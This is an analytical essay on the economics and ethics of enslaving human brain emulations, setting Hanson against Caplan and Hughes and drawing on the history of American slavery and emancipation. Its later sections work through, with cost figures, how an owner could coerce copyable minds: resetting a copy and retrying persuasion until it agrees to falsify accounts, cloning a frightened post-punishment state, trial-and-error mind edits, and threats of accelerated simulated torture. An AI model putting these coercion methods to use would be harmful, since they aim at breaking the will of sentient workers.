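Hanson is right that low wages remove most of the profit when workers are poorly motivated and monitoring is expensive. A fall in the wage from $100 to $40 removes 84 percent of the profit, and a further fall to $20 removes the rest. But the $8 left at a $40 wage is still a 40 percent return on the $20 the owner spends each year. With slightly better workers and cheaper monitoring, an owner at the top of Hanson's wage range makes $24 on an outlay of $12, a very good return unless he also has to recover the cost of expensive training. So a factor of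 four is too wide a range to show that slavery wouldn't pay, and Hanson needs most wages to be in the lower half of it.

At the very bottom of the range, it would be almost impossible to profit from owning a worker unless s were above 1. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that if emulations earned only 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 percent of their upkeep would use up the surplus. The reader added that a buyer with even a mild preference for free labour would then choose it, because it would cost hardly any more.

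Hanson's estimate assumes that many people's emulations already compete for jobs. When firms have scanned only a few dozen people, wages could be many times the cost of hardware, and owning a good worker would be very profitable. Legislatures would be deciding at the same time whether to allow such ownership. If they did, owners who had grown rich from the first emulations would have money to spend on keeping it legal.

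### Minimum wages and hidden slaves

People who dislike subsistence wages often suggest minimum wages for emulations or limits on copying. Hanson argues in his post on Russian serfdom that this would be dangerous. In his example, an emulation costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, so many people would be tempted to copy emulations against their will, hide them in secret computers, and torture them into working. To find the victims, the authorities might have to keep inspecting every object that could contain a computer. He thinks it would be much safer to let wages fall until there was little to gain from enslaving anyone.

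The arithmetic supports him against a minimum wage of $100, since even the least productive slave in the table earns her owner $50, but much less against a modest one. A minimum wage of $25 would pay every free copy two and a half times her running cost, and an owner would lose $2.50 a year on each slave like the least productive one. Hidden slavery should also cost more than legal slavery, because the owner has to conceal the hardware and sell the work without anyone asking who did it. The highest safe minimum wage is the wage at which an illegal owner breaks even. If a slave does 90 percent as much work as a free worker and costs $2 to monitor, that is only about $13. If slaves outperform free workers, no minimum wage is safe, but then low wages don't protect anyone either.

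Rich countries already have a much larger gap between wages and the cost of keeping a person alive, and nobody proposes to cut wages there to discourage slavery. Governments outlaw forced labour and look for it instead. Hanson could reply that a person is harder to hide than a computer, since neighbours may see her and she may escape. That is a good reason to worry about detection, but it applies to any well-paid emulation, whatever the reason for her high wages.

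Like governments, firms and copy families that limit copying would keep wages up. If high wages attract slavers, those wages would attract them too, so it would be odd to object only when a legislature was responsible.

### How common slavery has been

In his review of the literature on slavery, Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority of the population even where slavery was common, and put them at about 10 percent "in the Roman Empire and US south". He cited this against Caplan to argue that ancient society never got close to a world in which every worker was a slave.

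The American figure of 10 percent is too low for the South. A reader objected that slaves were 57 percent of the population in South Carolina and at least 25 percent in Tennessee. A reply, apparently from Hanson, explained that the 10 percent was for the whole United States. Even for the whole country, 10 percent is too low. The 1860 census counted about 3.95 million slaves among 31.4 million people, or nearly 13 percent, and the share was higher in every earlier census. Slaves were about 32 percent of the population in the fifteen states where slavery was legal and about 39 percent in the eleven that seceded. The regional figures are the relevant ones for emulations because they show how far slavery spread where it was legal and profitable.

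Hanson's figure of 0.3 percent for the world today is more accurate. Raster cites an estimate by the United Nations' International Labour Organization that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. That is about 0.35 percent of the world's population.

If serfs count, most people in some societies have been unfree. According to Raster, ethnic Estonians made up about 90 percent of Estonia's population in the late seventeenth century, and the great majority of non-Germans there were serfs. On the eve of emancipation, nearly two-fifths of the population of European Russia were serfs who worked for noble landowners or paid them dues. Serfs had more control over their daily lives than slaves on a cotton plantation, so these cases don't show that full control could spread as widely. But Hanson's packages of rights include milder forms of ownership, and those have sometimes covered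 most of a country's workers.

Historical data on slavery are also a poor guide to emulations because they partly reflect how hard it was to get slaves. Hanson writes that most slaves were war captives, who became valuable only after a dangerous journey to somewhere that could use them. Slave populations usually shrank until the next war, probably because high interest rates made it unprofitable to raise children for sale. He describes the American South as unusual because its slaves lived long and had children. Interest rates were low there, and a ban on importing slaves gave planters a reason to keep the people they had.

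None of this would limit an owner of emulations, who could fill a whole sector with copies of one enslaved worker. Hanson concludes that the number of slaves would depend on demand, meaning how many jobs an owned worker could do more cheaply than a free one. He expects only a few such jobs, in unusual parts of a very large economy.

That conclusion is reasonable if he is right about motivation, but it weakens his historical argument against Caplan. Rome may have had few slaves because it couldn't get more at a worthwhile price, so its example doesn't show how many slaves an economy would use if they cost almost nothing to make. Emulations could also be sorted by trade. Suppose owned workers were worse than free ones at management, research and sales, but slightly better at checking invoices and very cheap to monitor while doing it. An owner would need to start with only one invoice clerk,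 and within a few days her copies could replace every free invoice clerk in the country.

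## What legal freedom is worth to a worker paid only subsistence

Even if Hanson is right that free labour would usually be cheaper than owned labour, the free workers might live no better than slaves. He expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, because competition keeps wages near the running cost. Suppose a firm employs one free copy of the accountant and owns another. The free copy earns enough to rent her hardware and very little else, while the firm pays for the same hardware for the owned copy, who earns nothing. Someone who watched them for a year might not be able to tell which one was free.

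The sceptical case is even stronger for copies that exist only briefly. Hanson thinks most emulations would be temporary copies that end after a short task, often one that takes about an hour of the copy's own time. A copy that lasts an hour would have no use for savings and no time to look for a better job.

### The argument over wage slavery

Writers made similar claims about factory workers before the American Civil War. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer who defended slavery, argued in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that free labourers were "slaves without masters". He claimed that their employers took much of what they produced and owed them nothing when they were sick or old, whereas a slaveholder had to feed and house his workers for life. Karl Marx, who opposed slavery, had made a related comparison in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849) to attack employers. He wrote that a slave belongs to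 one owner, while a free worker sells himself piece by piece. The worker can leave any one capitalist, but he can't leave the whole class of capitalists without starving.

According to the introduction to *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the bioethicist James Hughes wrote that Hanson's emulation scenario repeats Marx's vision of universal poverty, "but this time in the Matrix". Marx's point fits emulations well, because an emulation who finds no work loses the machine she thinks with. Fitzhugh's point is much weaker for them, since an owner with no further use for an emulation could delete her and pay nothing for her old age.

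As a slave in Baltimore, Frederick Douglass caulked ships for up to $1.50 a day and handed the money to his master, Hugh Auld. In 1838 Auld let him find his own work in return for $3 a week, and Douglass paid for his own board, clothes and tools. According to Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, slaves in Southern cities often worked on similar terms. Douglass complained that the arrangement gave him a free man's worries as well as a slave's disadvantages. He escaped to Massachusetts that September. White caulkers there refused to work beside him, so he took labouring jobs at about a dollar a day, less than he had earned in Baltimore. But he wrote of his first job, "I was now my own master."

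In an 1850 lecture, Douglass rejected the claim that Irish peasants were worse off than American slaves. The Irishman might be in rags, he said, but he was still the master of his own body. Douglass also thought, however, that poverty could take away much of what emancipation had given. In 1883, when many Black farm workers were in debt to landowners and shopkeepers, he warned of a slavery of wages "only a little less galling and crushing in its effects than chattel slavery".

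### What a free emulation would keep

A free emulation could use some of her rights without spending anything, such as the right to veto new copies of herself. If the accountant finds her job miserable, she can refuse to let more copies be made to do it, whereas an owner could start a million more. She could also refuse edits to her mind. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, which would limit how badly an employer could treat free workers. An owner with a backup could restart an owned worker who had ended her life.

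If every employer paid about the running cost, changing employer would bring little or no extra pay, but it would still let a worker get away from a cruel manager. Caplan's argument that owners would use terror depends on slaves being unable to leave. He says the research that finds fear a poor motivator studied workers who were free to quit, and that terror works on people who can't leave, even in complex jobs. If he is right, the freedom to quit protects a worker from terror even when her wage is no higher than a slave's upkeep.

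Southern employers behaved as if this freedom mattered. *Quotation of the Day* (Boudreaux 2017) quotes the economic historian Stanley Lebergott on the laws that followed emancipation, under which the "criminals" included planters who offered higher wages to attract labour and landowners who offered sharecroppers a larger part of the crop. Employers would have had little reason to want such laws if freed people had gained nothing by moving. But part of the gain was higher pay, which emulations on subsistence wages could not expect.

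An emulation needs some money to save and retire, but surprisingly little. Hanson notes that in poor societies that allowed slavery, the people at the bottom were often slaves. A failing emulation could instead run more slowly and stay free. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a year at normal speed costs $100 and an emulation has saved $10. She can run at a thousandth of normal speed for 10 cents a year, and her $10 in a bond paying 1 percent would cover this indefinitely. She would experience about one week every twenty years. Thousands of copies could also pool their savings and let one, chosen at random, retire on the whole sum while the rest ended.

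Slowing down would not rescue an emulation who had no savings and whose work had lost its value. It cuts her rent and her output equally, so if an hour of her work earns less than an hour of her hardware costs, she loses money at every speed. Slow retirement is therefore useful to someone with savings. On the figures above, an emulation who saved 1 percent of a $100 wage would have enough after ten years, provided no lender could take it. An owner could offer the same retirement for $10 but would not be obliged to.

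A free emulation might also be able to vote. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. A retiree running at a thousandth of normal speed would then have a thousandth of a normal vote. Hughes suggests that a legislature might need two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies. Either system would give free emulations some influence over the law, though a copy that lived for an hour would have to rely on its family to vote in its interest.

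### Living under a kind owner

Suppose the accountant's owner never hurts her, edits her or makes her work longer than her free colleague. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, she is still unfree. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as the power to interfere in another person's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to consider that person's interests or opinions. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but only because the master allows it. Both of them know that he has to keep the master in a good mood.

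That August, Douglass went to a religious meeting outside Baltimore without permission and paid Hugh Auld his $3 late. Auld cancelled their arrangement and told him to bring his tools home. A free tenant who paid late would have owed money, but his landlord could not have taken over his working life. Kindness didn't give a slave much security either. Auld's wife, Sophia, had at first been kind to Douglass as a child, but when his legal owner died he still had to go back to the plantation, where valuers priced him alongside the horses and pigs.

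Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a person's freedom is reduced by the probability of interference, so a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has lost very little. This seems right if the master's kindness is guaranteed, but an emulation's owner could die, go bankrupt or sell her. If the chance of one of these happening is 1 percent a year, the chance over fifty years is about 40 percent. So even on the critics' view, an emulation with a kind owner would usually lose a good deal of freedom by being owned.

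Pettit's argument also shows why legal freedom might not be enough. If only one company had machines that could run the accountant, it could set her rent and threaten to evict her whenever she displeased it. She would be legally free but still dominated. Several competing hosts and a right to move between them would remove most of this power, even if her wage stayed the same.

### What freed people did with their time

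The closest large test of what legal freedom is worth to poor workers came in 1865, when about four million enslaved Americans became free. Most had no land or savings. *One Kind of Freedom* (Ransom and Sutch, 1977) estimates that the hours worked per head by the rural Black population fell by between 28 and 37 percent after emancipation. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) reports that farm output in the slave states was 33 percent lower in 1880 than in 1860. Ransom and Sutch attributed the drop to the fall in labour rather than war damage.

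Historians have disputed the size of the fall, most of which came from women and children leaving field work. Ng and Virts (1989), in *The Value of Freedom*, note that the estimate relies on the occupations people reported to census takers, who often missed the farm work of white women and children, but they argue that this error was much less common for Black families. They also point out that slaves on the plantations John Olson studied worked considerably longer than the average for 1860, which suggests that the true fall could be larger. Hornbeck and Logan think the fall among women is overstated, because many moved from the fields to unpaid work for their own families. The change still matters, because a mother who looks after her own children instead of picking an owner's cotton has gained something even if she works just as long.

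In Hornbeck and Logan's round figures, an enslaved person produced about $60 a year and consumed about $30 of it, while a free person produced and received about $40. Emancipation therefore raised a person's consumption by about $10 and also gave them more leisure, which is the main reason output fell by about $20.

An emulation on a subsistence wage would get neither of these gains, because there would be almost no surplus for her owner to give back and she couldn't work much less and still pay for her hardware. Freedom would still give her the benefits that Ng and Virts couldn't measure. They valued leisure at the market wage and called the result a lower bound, partly because it left out the freedom to choose a spouse, speak, vote and decide what to buy. They also left out what they call the "pure joy of freedom". Hornbeck and Logan add that many freed people moved to be near relatives,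 even though slavery had put workers where they produced the most. Emulations could have families and friends too, and an owner could separate them.

Hornbeck and Logan try to estimate the value of emancipation in dollars. Studies of dangerous jobs suggest that people value their lives at roughly 100 to 200 times their annual income. Using 150, Hornbeck and Logan value an enslaved person's life at $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest. They treat the $420 as the yearly cost of being a slave and subtract the $60 that owners paid or took. This leaves a gain of $360 a year for each person freed, which for four million people equals 35 percent of American output in 1860. The estimate depends on the assumption that being enslaved is about as bad as dying. Many former slaves said they would rather die than go back, which is evidence that the cost was enormous but doesn't establish the $420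 figure.

### Why few would work in gangs

Freed people also refused gang work, in which groups on large plantations had worked all day at a pace set by a driver. Gangs produced more per worker, so planters tried to keep the system with free labour. According to Hornbeck and Logan, gang contracts after the war paid roughly 2.5 times the ordinary wage, and few people took them. At an income of $40, this puts the cost of gang work to the worker at more than $100 a year. On this measure alone, the gain from emancipation was 3.8 percent of national output.

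In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman had already used the refusal of gang work to estimate what slavery cost its victims. Slavery Remembrance Day's *output inefficiency* (2019) reports their result as $84 million in 1850, or about $26 for each enslaved person. The same post reports that Jeffrey Hummel, using other scholars' estimates, calculated that the economy as a whole lost between $38 million and $176 million. A range that wide means the method gives only a rough idea of the cost.

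A review, *Fogel & Engerman, "Time on the Cross"*, objects that the book never gives a convincing reason why large farms with free workers failed after the war. If gangs were so productive, someone should have been able to profit by hiring one. Hornbeck and Logan's figures suggest a reason, which is that a gang worker produced at most about 50% more than a free one, so no planter could afford to pay 2.5 times the wage for long. Contracts at that wage were therefore probably unusual, and 2.5 is a poor guide to what most workers would have accepted. Some may have refused because they didn't trust a former owner to pay. Hornbeck and Logan describe a Tennessee planter who promised two freedmen a share of the crop and then ordered them off his land.

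These refusals changed Southern farming because planters had no one else to hire. *After Slavery*, a review essay, describes how planters soon lost hope of replacing freed people with white immigrants. They turned instead to restrictive laws and terror, and refused to sell land to Black buyers. Debt further limited people's choices. In a later essay, also called *One Kind of Freedom*, Ransom and Sutch conclude that 30 percent of farms in the cotton regions were locked into growing cotton.

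Emulations would have less bargaining power than the freed people did, because an employer could copy one who accepted the terms. An emulated accountant who refused the equivalent of gang labour would spare herself and her future copies, but she would not improve the job for anyone else.

### Hughes's labour laws and Hanson's reply

This is a reason to regulate the work itself. In his debate with Hanson, which began in 2006, Hughes proposed limiting work to 50 hours a week and requiring emulations to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves. He would also restrict copying and ban drugs and chips that make workers loyal. Banning loyalty drugs would protect workers more than a right to refuse them would, because employers could otherwise turn away anyone who didn't take them.

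Hanson replied that wages far above the cost of an upload would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all". Hughes agreed that regulation would reduce the incentive to make them, and compared it to compulsory schooling, which made children less profitable to have. Hanson also doubted that governments could enforce high wages, because employers could secretly run copies of themselves instead of hiring. He expects high wages to encourage hidden slavery for much the same reason. In his example, hardware costs $1 a year, the legal wage is $100, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally costs $1 million, but he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies are unlikely to report him. Hanson thought it would be hard to raise wages above about ten times the unregulated level.

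This is a good objection to a wage of $100 a year, but Hughes's limit on hours would cost employers much less. A twelve-hour day is 84 hours a week. If the law cut this to 50, the hourly wage would have to rise by 68 percent for a copy to still cover her running cost. Smith would need 16,800 legal copies instead of 10,000, so cheating would save him $6,800 a year, compared with $990,000 in Hanson's example. The limit also need not prevent many emulations from existing. Each copy would still earn about $1 a year, so if firms spent the same total on labour, the same number of copies could exist, each working less. If firms spent a tenth less, there would be a tenth fewer copies.

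But copying would make the limit on hours easy to evade. Slate Star Codex describes an emulation who spends every day on holiday. Each morning a firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. The copies remember a life of constant leisure, and a 50-hour weekly limit would not protect them because none works more than 24 hours. The rule on computing time would prevent this, because the holiday uses only about 0.1 percent of the family's computing time and the working copies get no leisure. Hughes's two rules would therefore need to be combined, with the second applied to each copy separately. Hanson and Hughes agreed that enforcing high wages would require some form of global government, since employers would otherwise move to places without the rules.

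Their deeper disagreement is about people who don't exist yet. Hughes holds that only existing people have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks it is good to create people whose lives are worth living. Policies that greatly raise wages would prevent vast numbers of such lives, which he counts against them, though not necessarily decisively. He says he has never found Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" repugnant, which is that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one.

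Someone who accepts Hanson's view still needs to know whether the copies' lives are worth living. If emulations were free, their choices would provide some evidence, because those who had done a job could refuse to be copied to do more of it. An owner could keep copying a worker who wished she had never existed, so the number of her copies would be evidence only that she was profitable.

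## How an owner could coerce a worker who can be copied, reset and edited

An owner still has to get useful work out of copies who would rather not exist. In the profit formula, s is an owned worker's output relative to a free worker's, and m is what the owner spends on monitoring her. Economists who study human slavery have found that force raised output in some jobs and lowered it in others. Unlike a slaveholder, an owner of emulations could undo a punishment, repeat a conversation from the same starting point, or compare a worker with an exact copy of herself.

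### Where pain worked and where it failed

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that threats of pain suit jobs that need effort, such as digging and carrying, while rewards suit jobs that need care. Fear and anger both raise arousal, which helps people lift things but makes them worse at delicate or mental work. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, although historians have since doubted that figure. His better evidence comes from the silver mines of colonial Potosí, where unfree workers carried and ground the ore but the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

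A careless or angry worker can also ruin the things he works with. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave could damage about $200 worth of the animals, tools and buildings he worked with, a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements that one slave tended cost about five times as much as he did. An emulated accountant could do far more damage relative to her cost, since she might cost $10 a year to run and have access to accounts worth millions.

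Whether an employer uses pain also depends on the worker's alternatives. In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) models a worker who accepts a job only if she expects to do at least as well there as elsewhere. If she has good alternatives, an employer who beats her has to pay her extra to stay, so pain falls mostly on people whose alternatives are bad. Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the Industrial Revolution beat children but not adults. An enslaved emulation would have even worse alternatives than a factory child, because she couldn't leave the machine unless somebody sent her file elsewhere.

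*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2010) models an employer who can make a worker's alternatives worse. A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of her best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can do to her before she gets away. Each extra dollar of *g* lets him offer a dollar less for good work. He pays for good work only when she succeeds, so if she succeeds with probability *a*, the extra dollar of *g* saves him an average of *a* dollars. He adds coercion until the next unit costs as much as it saves. More effort makes success more likely and so increases the saving, which means an employer who wants more effort coerces more. Coercion also raises effort.

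Coercion might cost almost nothing for an owner who controls the hardware. If it cost nothing, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict maximum effort and no reward, which is close to Caplan's forecast. But the model assumes that the employer can see whether the work succeeded and that success depends only on effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their coercer, which may be one reason coercion has been more common in unskilled work.

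Owners of skilled slaves often let them earn money and buy their freedom. The economist Ronald Findlay modelled this in 1975 as an incentive that makes slaves work harder than supervision alone could. The practice was much more common among urban craftsmen than on plantations. An owner of emulations could offer freedom at little loss, since he would give up only one copy and keep the template. But he could also take the worker's savings, roll her back to the day before she started saving, and collect the same extra effort again. Any worker who understood rollback would know this, so the owner couldn't make a credible promise unless somebody else enforced it.

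### Output in the cotton gangs

Cotton picking mostly takes effort, and the best evidence that force can raise output comes from the slave gangs on large plantations. In *Time on the Cross*, Fogel and Engerman estimated that Southern slave farms produced 35 percent more than Northern family farms from the same land, labour and capital. In *Without Consent or Contract* (1989), Fogel put the advantage of gang plantations over free farms at 39 percent. He attributed it to the pace of the work, estimating that a slave in a gang produced in about 35 minutes what a free farmer produced in an hour.

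Critics dispute how much of this was due to effort. The economic historian Gavin Wright pointed out that the estimates rely on the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptionally large cotton crop at a time of strong demand. Large plantations grew more cotton than small farms did, so they gained more from a good cotton year. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode later found that the amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, and credited most of the increase to new varieties that were easier to pick. Hornbeck and Logan's upper limit of 50 percent more output for a gang worker is probably generous.

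Planters kept up this pace without beating most workers on most days. Fogel and Engerman counted 160 whippings in about two years on Bennet Barrow's Louisiana plantation, or 0.7 a year for each hand. The historian Herbert Gutman replied that this meant a whipping every four or five days, and that other slaves would have known about each one. Both descriptions are accurate. One beating can frighten everyone who hears of it, so threatening workers may cost an owner much less than punishing them.

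### Scientists under Stalin

Caplan thinks terror can also motivate skilled workers, provided they can't quit. His example, in a June 2016 post on Econlib, is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists "worked in the shadow of death" and reached their goal quickly. Hanson noted that Caplan called this example powerful but conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves were usually unproductive. Caplan says their output was low because the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce anything.

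The Soviet nuclear programme shows that brilliant people can do excellent work while afraid for their lives, but it doesn't show that fear was the best way to motivate them. Spies had given the Soviet scientists detailed plans of the American bomb, and the government rewarded success with money, cars and country houses. The Americans had built theirs first, in about three years, with scientists who could resign, as Joseph Rotblat did.

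The prison laboratories called *sharashki* are a closer parallel to slavery. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists who had trained before the revolution but needed their experience. The authorities accused them of sabotage, locked them up and made them work on weapons and industrial improvements. Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber in one of these laboratories. The prisoners ate and slept better than those in ordinary camps, and they knew the police could send them back to one. They also hoped for release, which Tupolev got in 1941. This arrangement was closer to Hanson's mixed control than to full control, although nobody could resign.

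Coercion worked less well where officials couldn't judge the results. The Gulag also had medical laboratories, and *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016) argues that scientists there had to produce work that suited their administrators, which distorted the science. Officials could quickly see whether an aircraft flew, but they might never find out that a medical finding was wrong.

### Undoing a punishment

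Punishing a human slave could cost the owner money, because a beaten worker might be too injured to work or angry enough to burn down a barn. In a July 2016 Econlib post, Caplan mentions that some owners sent rebellious slaves to paid "breakers", and argues that docile slaves are more profitable because they save this expense.

Frederick Douglass spent a year with a slave breaker named Edward Covey, who whipped him almost every week for the first six months. Douglass wrote that it broke him "in body, soul, and spirit". Then he fought Covey for nearly two hours, and Covey never whipped him again. If Douglass had been an emulation, Covey could have restored him from a copy saved that morning. Douglass would have had no memory of winning, and Covey could have used what he learned from losing to try something different.

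Resetting a worker to a state from before a punishment erases the worker's fear of the next one along with the resentment. The owner could avoid this by saving a state from after the punishment, when the worker is frightened but still able to work, and copying that. A reader of Hanson's post on slavery at Overcoming Bias suggested raising one emulation in a very punishing environment, copying it, and then only pretending that the copies would suffer the same if they disobeyed. If breaking one worker cost $1,000 and the owner made a million copies, that would come to a tenth of a cent per copy.

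This removes one of the main costs of slavery, but it gives the whole workforce the same fear. On Fenoaltea's account, that fear would improve simple work but harm work that requires care. Another reader of Overcoming Bias argued that an emulation uses computing time to remember and dread torture, so beyond some point more fear reduces the work it does. The copies might also find out that the punishments had stopped, and the owner would then have to punish some of them or start again from the template.

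### Asking a thousand times

Rollback is probably more useful against refusal than against resistance. An employer can ask a human several times to take a bad job, but she remembers the earlier attempts and gets more suspicious. An owner can reset an emulation after each refusal and repeat the request as if it were the first.

Suppose the accountant's owner wants her to falsify a client's accounts, and each approach has a 0.5 percent chance of persuading her. He tries 1,000 approaches from the same saved state, varying the argument, the threat, the person who asks and the story behind the request. The chance that all of them fail is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7 percent, so he has about a 99.3 percent chance of getting at least one agreement. If each attempt takes ten minutes of her time, the search takes about a week of her time, which costs around 19 cents when a year costs $10. At a thousand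 times human speed, the search finishes in ten minutes. He can then save the version of her that agreed and copy it as often as he likes.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that she could be persuaded. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that nothing would persuade her, and that otherwise each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is now only about half, and further attempts barely raise it. Some people would refuse whatever anyone said to them, however often they were asked.

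The worker's agreement may also not last. If only one in a hundred agreements lasted through a week of testing, the owner would need about 60,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of getting one that did. At the same prices, the conversations and tests together would cost about $70, which is affordable for anyone planning to run thousands of copies of the worker who agreed.

The accountant's one defence is knowing that this is possible. If she finds an unusual request strangely convincing, she can treat that as a sign that her owner has already tried hundreds of others, and refuse on principle. The owner could search for an approach that gets past this rule too, but the rule would make each attempt less likely to work, and a volunteer could practise it before her scan.

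### Starting every task rested

Owners who overworked their slaves lost work to fatigue, illness and early deaths. An owner of emulations could avoid these losses by restarting a rested copy for each short task, as Shulman suggests. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also discusses routinely ending and restarting emulated workers. A slave's purchase price gave his owner some reason to keep him alive, but a copy costs almost nothing to replace, so an owner could work an emulation to collapse every day.

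The method suits tasks that take less than an hour and need little background. On longer jobs, each new copy has to catch up. An accountant who needs an hour to read the file before every eight-hour shift spends a ninth of her time on it. If she always restarts from the same state, she also never improves, while a free colleague who improved by half a percent each week would be 30 percent better after a year. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a worker has learned what the task requires, but that state would also include whatever she had come to think of her owner by then.

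The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, imagines repeated restarts of an emulated mind. It is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first executable image of a human brain, taken from a neuroscience student named Miguel Acevedo. The image has spread beyond his control, and people have run millions of copies of it. Each copy wakes in the same state, pleased that the scan has worked. In a neutral technical tone, the article describes how long a copy can work before it deteriorates, and mentions procedures for "securing the upload's cooperation" without saying what they involve. The image becomes less useful over the years as its language and knowledge of the world go out of date. The story is fiction and is not evidence of what would happen, but it illustrates the problem of lost learning clearly.

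### Removing a memory

Memory editing would let an owner remove a worker's grievances without losing her training. She could still know the tax code but forget that she had a daughter or had ever worked anywhere else. Slaveholders could not edit memories, although some separated families and banned languages for similar reasons.

Deleting a particular memory would be much harder than rollback, which only requires loading an old file. The owner would have to find the memory, and neuroscientists don't know how to locate a particular one among billions of connections, let alone remove everything that depends on it. A worker made to forget her daughter would still have a mother's habits and would remember several years that made no sense to her.

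An owner who doesn't know how to edit an emulation to make it more productive could use trial and error. Shulman thinks that most experiments with altering emulations would leave them cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but that a few might make them more productive, and that being able to delete the failures makes the search practical. If one edit in 10,000 works and each takes a week to test, the search uses about 192 years of running time, which costs about $1,900. If the damage takes a year to show, the owner has to run each copy for a year and the cost rises to $100,000, which is still cheap for a firm that plans to make a million copies. Neither figure includes the harm to the thousands of people whom the owner would impair or make mentally ill and then delete.

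The main obstacle to editing a worker is knowing whether the edit has succeeded. An owner can easily test whether an edited accountant still adds up correctly. It is harder to notice that she has lost the vague unease that used to make her check a suspicious invoice twice, because that loss shows only when a fraud gets past her.

### Threatening to delete a copy

A slaveholder who killed a slave lost the slave's sale price. By Fenoaltea's figures, that was about $800 for an average slave in 1860 and twice as much for a prime field hand, so a threat to kill was expensive to carry out. An owner who deletes a copy loses only the work she would have done next, and he can replace her in moments.

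The threat of deletion works only on a worker who minds being deleted. Hanson expects emulations who think of a copy's ending as like forgetting an evening to become more common. An owner who restarts his workers every hour needs people with that attitude, so he can't easily frighten them with deletion. A copy who expects to end when the hour is up, whatever she does, also has less to lose by disobeying.

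An owner could threaten to hurt a worker or another copy of her. At a thousand times human speed, a copy could suffer for a year of her own time in a single night. This would cost about $10, as much as running a worker for that year. An owner with thin margins couldn't afford to do it often, but he might need to do it only once and show the recording to the other copies.

### Learning the maximum from a few dozen copies

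Caplan's main economic argument is that an owner who doesn't know how much a slave can do has to guess. If he sets the quota too low, the slave coasts, and if he sets it too high, he punishes people who are already doing their best. Economists call what workers gain from knowing more than their boss an *information rent*. Caplan notes on Econlib that an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill 90 percent of his slaves. He thinks this lack of information is why real slave systems often added rewards to their threats.

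Copying would make it much easier for an owner to learn what a worker can do. Caplan proposes making a few dozen copies, giving them "life-or-death incentives to excel" and recording what they achieve. The owner then knows what every other copy can do, and can threaten horrible pain for anything less. A reader of Caplan's original post pointed out that the threat works only if emulations are motivated by pain, which Caplan doubts they would feel. Caplan could answer that an emulation would behave as if it felt pain, which is all the argument needs.

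The weak point in his plan is how to define "potential". Suppose 36 copies of the accountant check invoices as fast as they can, averaging 90 an hour with a standard deviation of 5. The best of them will probably manage about 100. If the owner makes that the quota, only about one copy in 44 will meet it on an ordinary day, and he will punish nearly everyone for bad luck. A quota of 82 would catch only about 5 percent of the copies who were doing their best. The others could coast a little, but a copy who slowed down much would soon miss the quota. So the owner still has to tolerate a little slack, but much less than a slaveholder did.

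He could reduce it further by giving two copies the same work. If he has a second copy, under strong incentives, redo one invoice batch in every hundred, any large difference shows that the first was not working hard. This raises his running cost by 1 percent, or 10 cents a year for each worker.

The workers might resist by all underperforming. Thirty-six copies who wake from the same state will reason in much the same way, so each may realise, without communicating, that working slowly during a test would get everyone an easier quota. An owner could respond by testing them secretly, or by punishing the slowest half, which gives each copy a reason to beat the others. He would probably succeed if the work were counting invoices, but would find it much harder if he didn't know what a good result looked like.

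### Work that nobody can replay

Hanson's fullest reply to Caplan is *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss who can watch every rower can whip the ones who slack. If he can see only the ship's speed, he has to reward or punish the whole crew together. If he learns only how long the voyage took, weather and luck affect the result so much that nobody gains much from rowing harder. Hanson argues that noisy measurements weaken every kind of incentive, including the harshest.

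A ship's captain is hard to manage because he chooses a route from what he knows about the weather and pirates. His employer wants him to use information that the employer doesn't have, and so must let him keep some of the gain. Hanson concedes that bosses would know the permanent abilities of emulations in a large copy family very well. But he thinks most information rents in modern jobs, the extra pay workers get for knowing things their bosses don't, come from the details of the situation. Individual copies would also differ in training and experience.

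Hanson's other reason for treating workers well is the risk of sabotage. Someone who hates her owner can look for ways to do damage that he won't notice, and a miserable worker can put off customers and colleagues. If an owned accountant does $1,000 of deliberate damage once in a hundred years of work, the damage costs her owner an average of $10 a year, as much as her hardware, power and cooling. Copying makes the risk more uneven, because a million copies from one resentful template might all find the same opportunity. But catching one would warn the owner about the rest.

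Caplan's argument is stronger for work done entirely inside a computer, which might be a large share of what emulations do. An owner could save the worker's surroundings as well as her mind, and put a second copy in the same situation, with the same emails and information. The "job context" that Hanson relies on would no longer be private. Shulman adds that owners could use staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software to learn where a worker's loyalties lie, which might expose some saboteurs before they acted.

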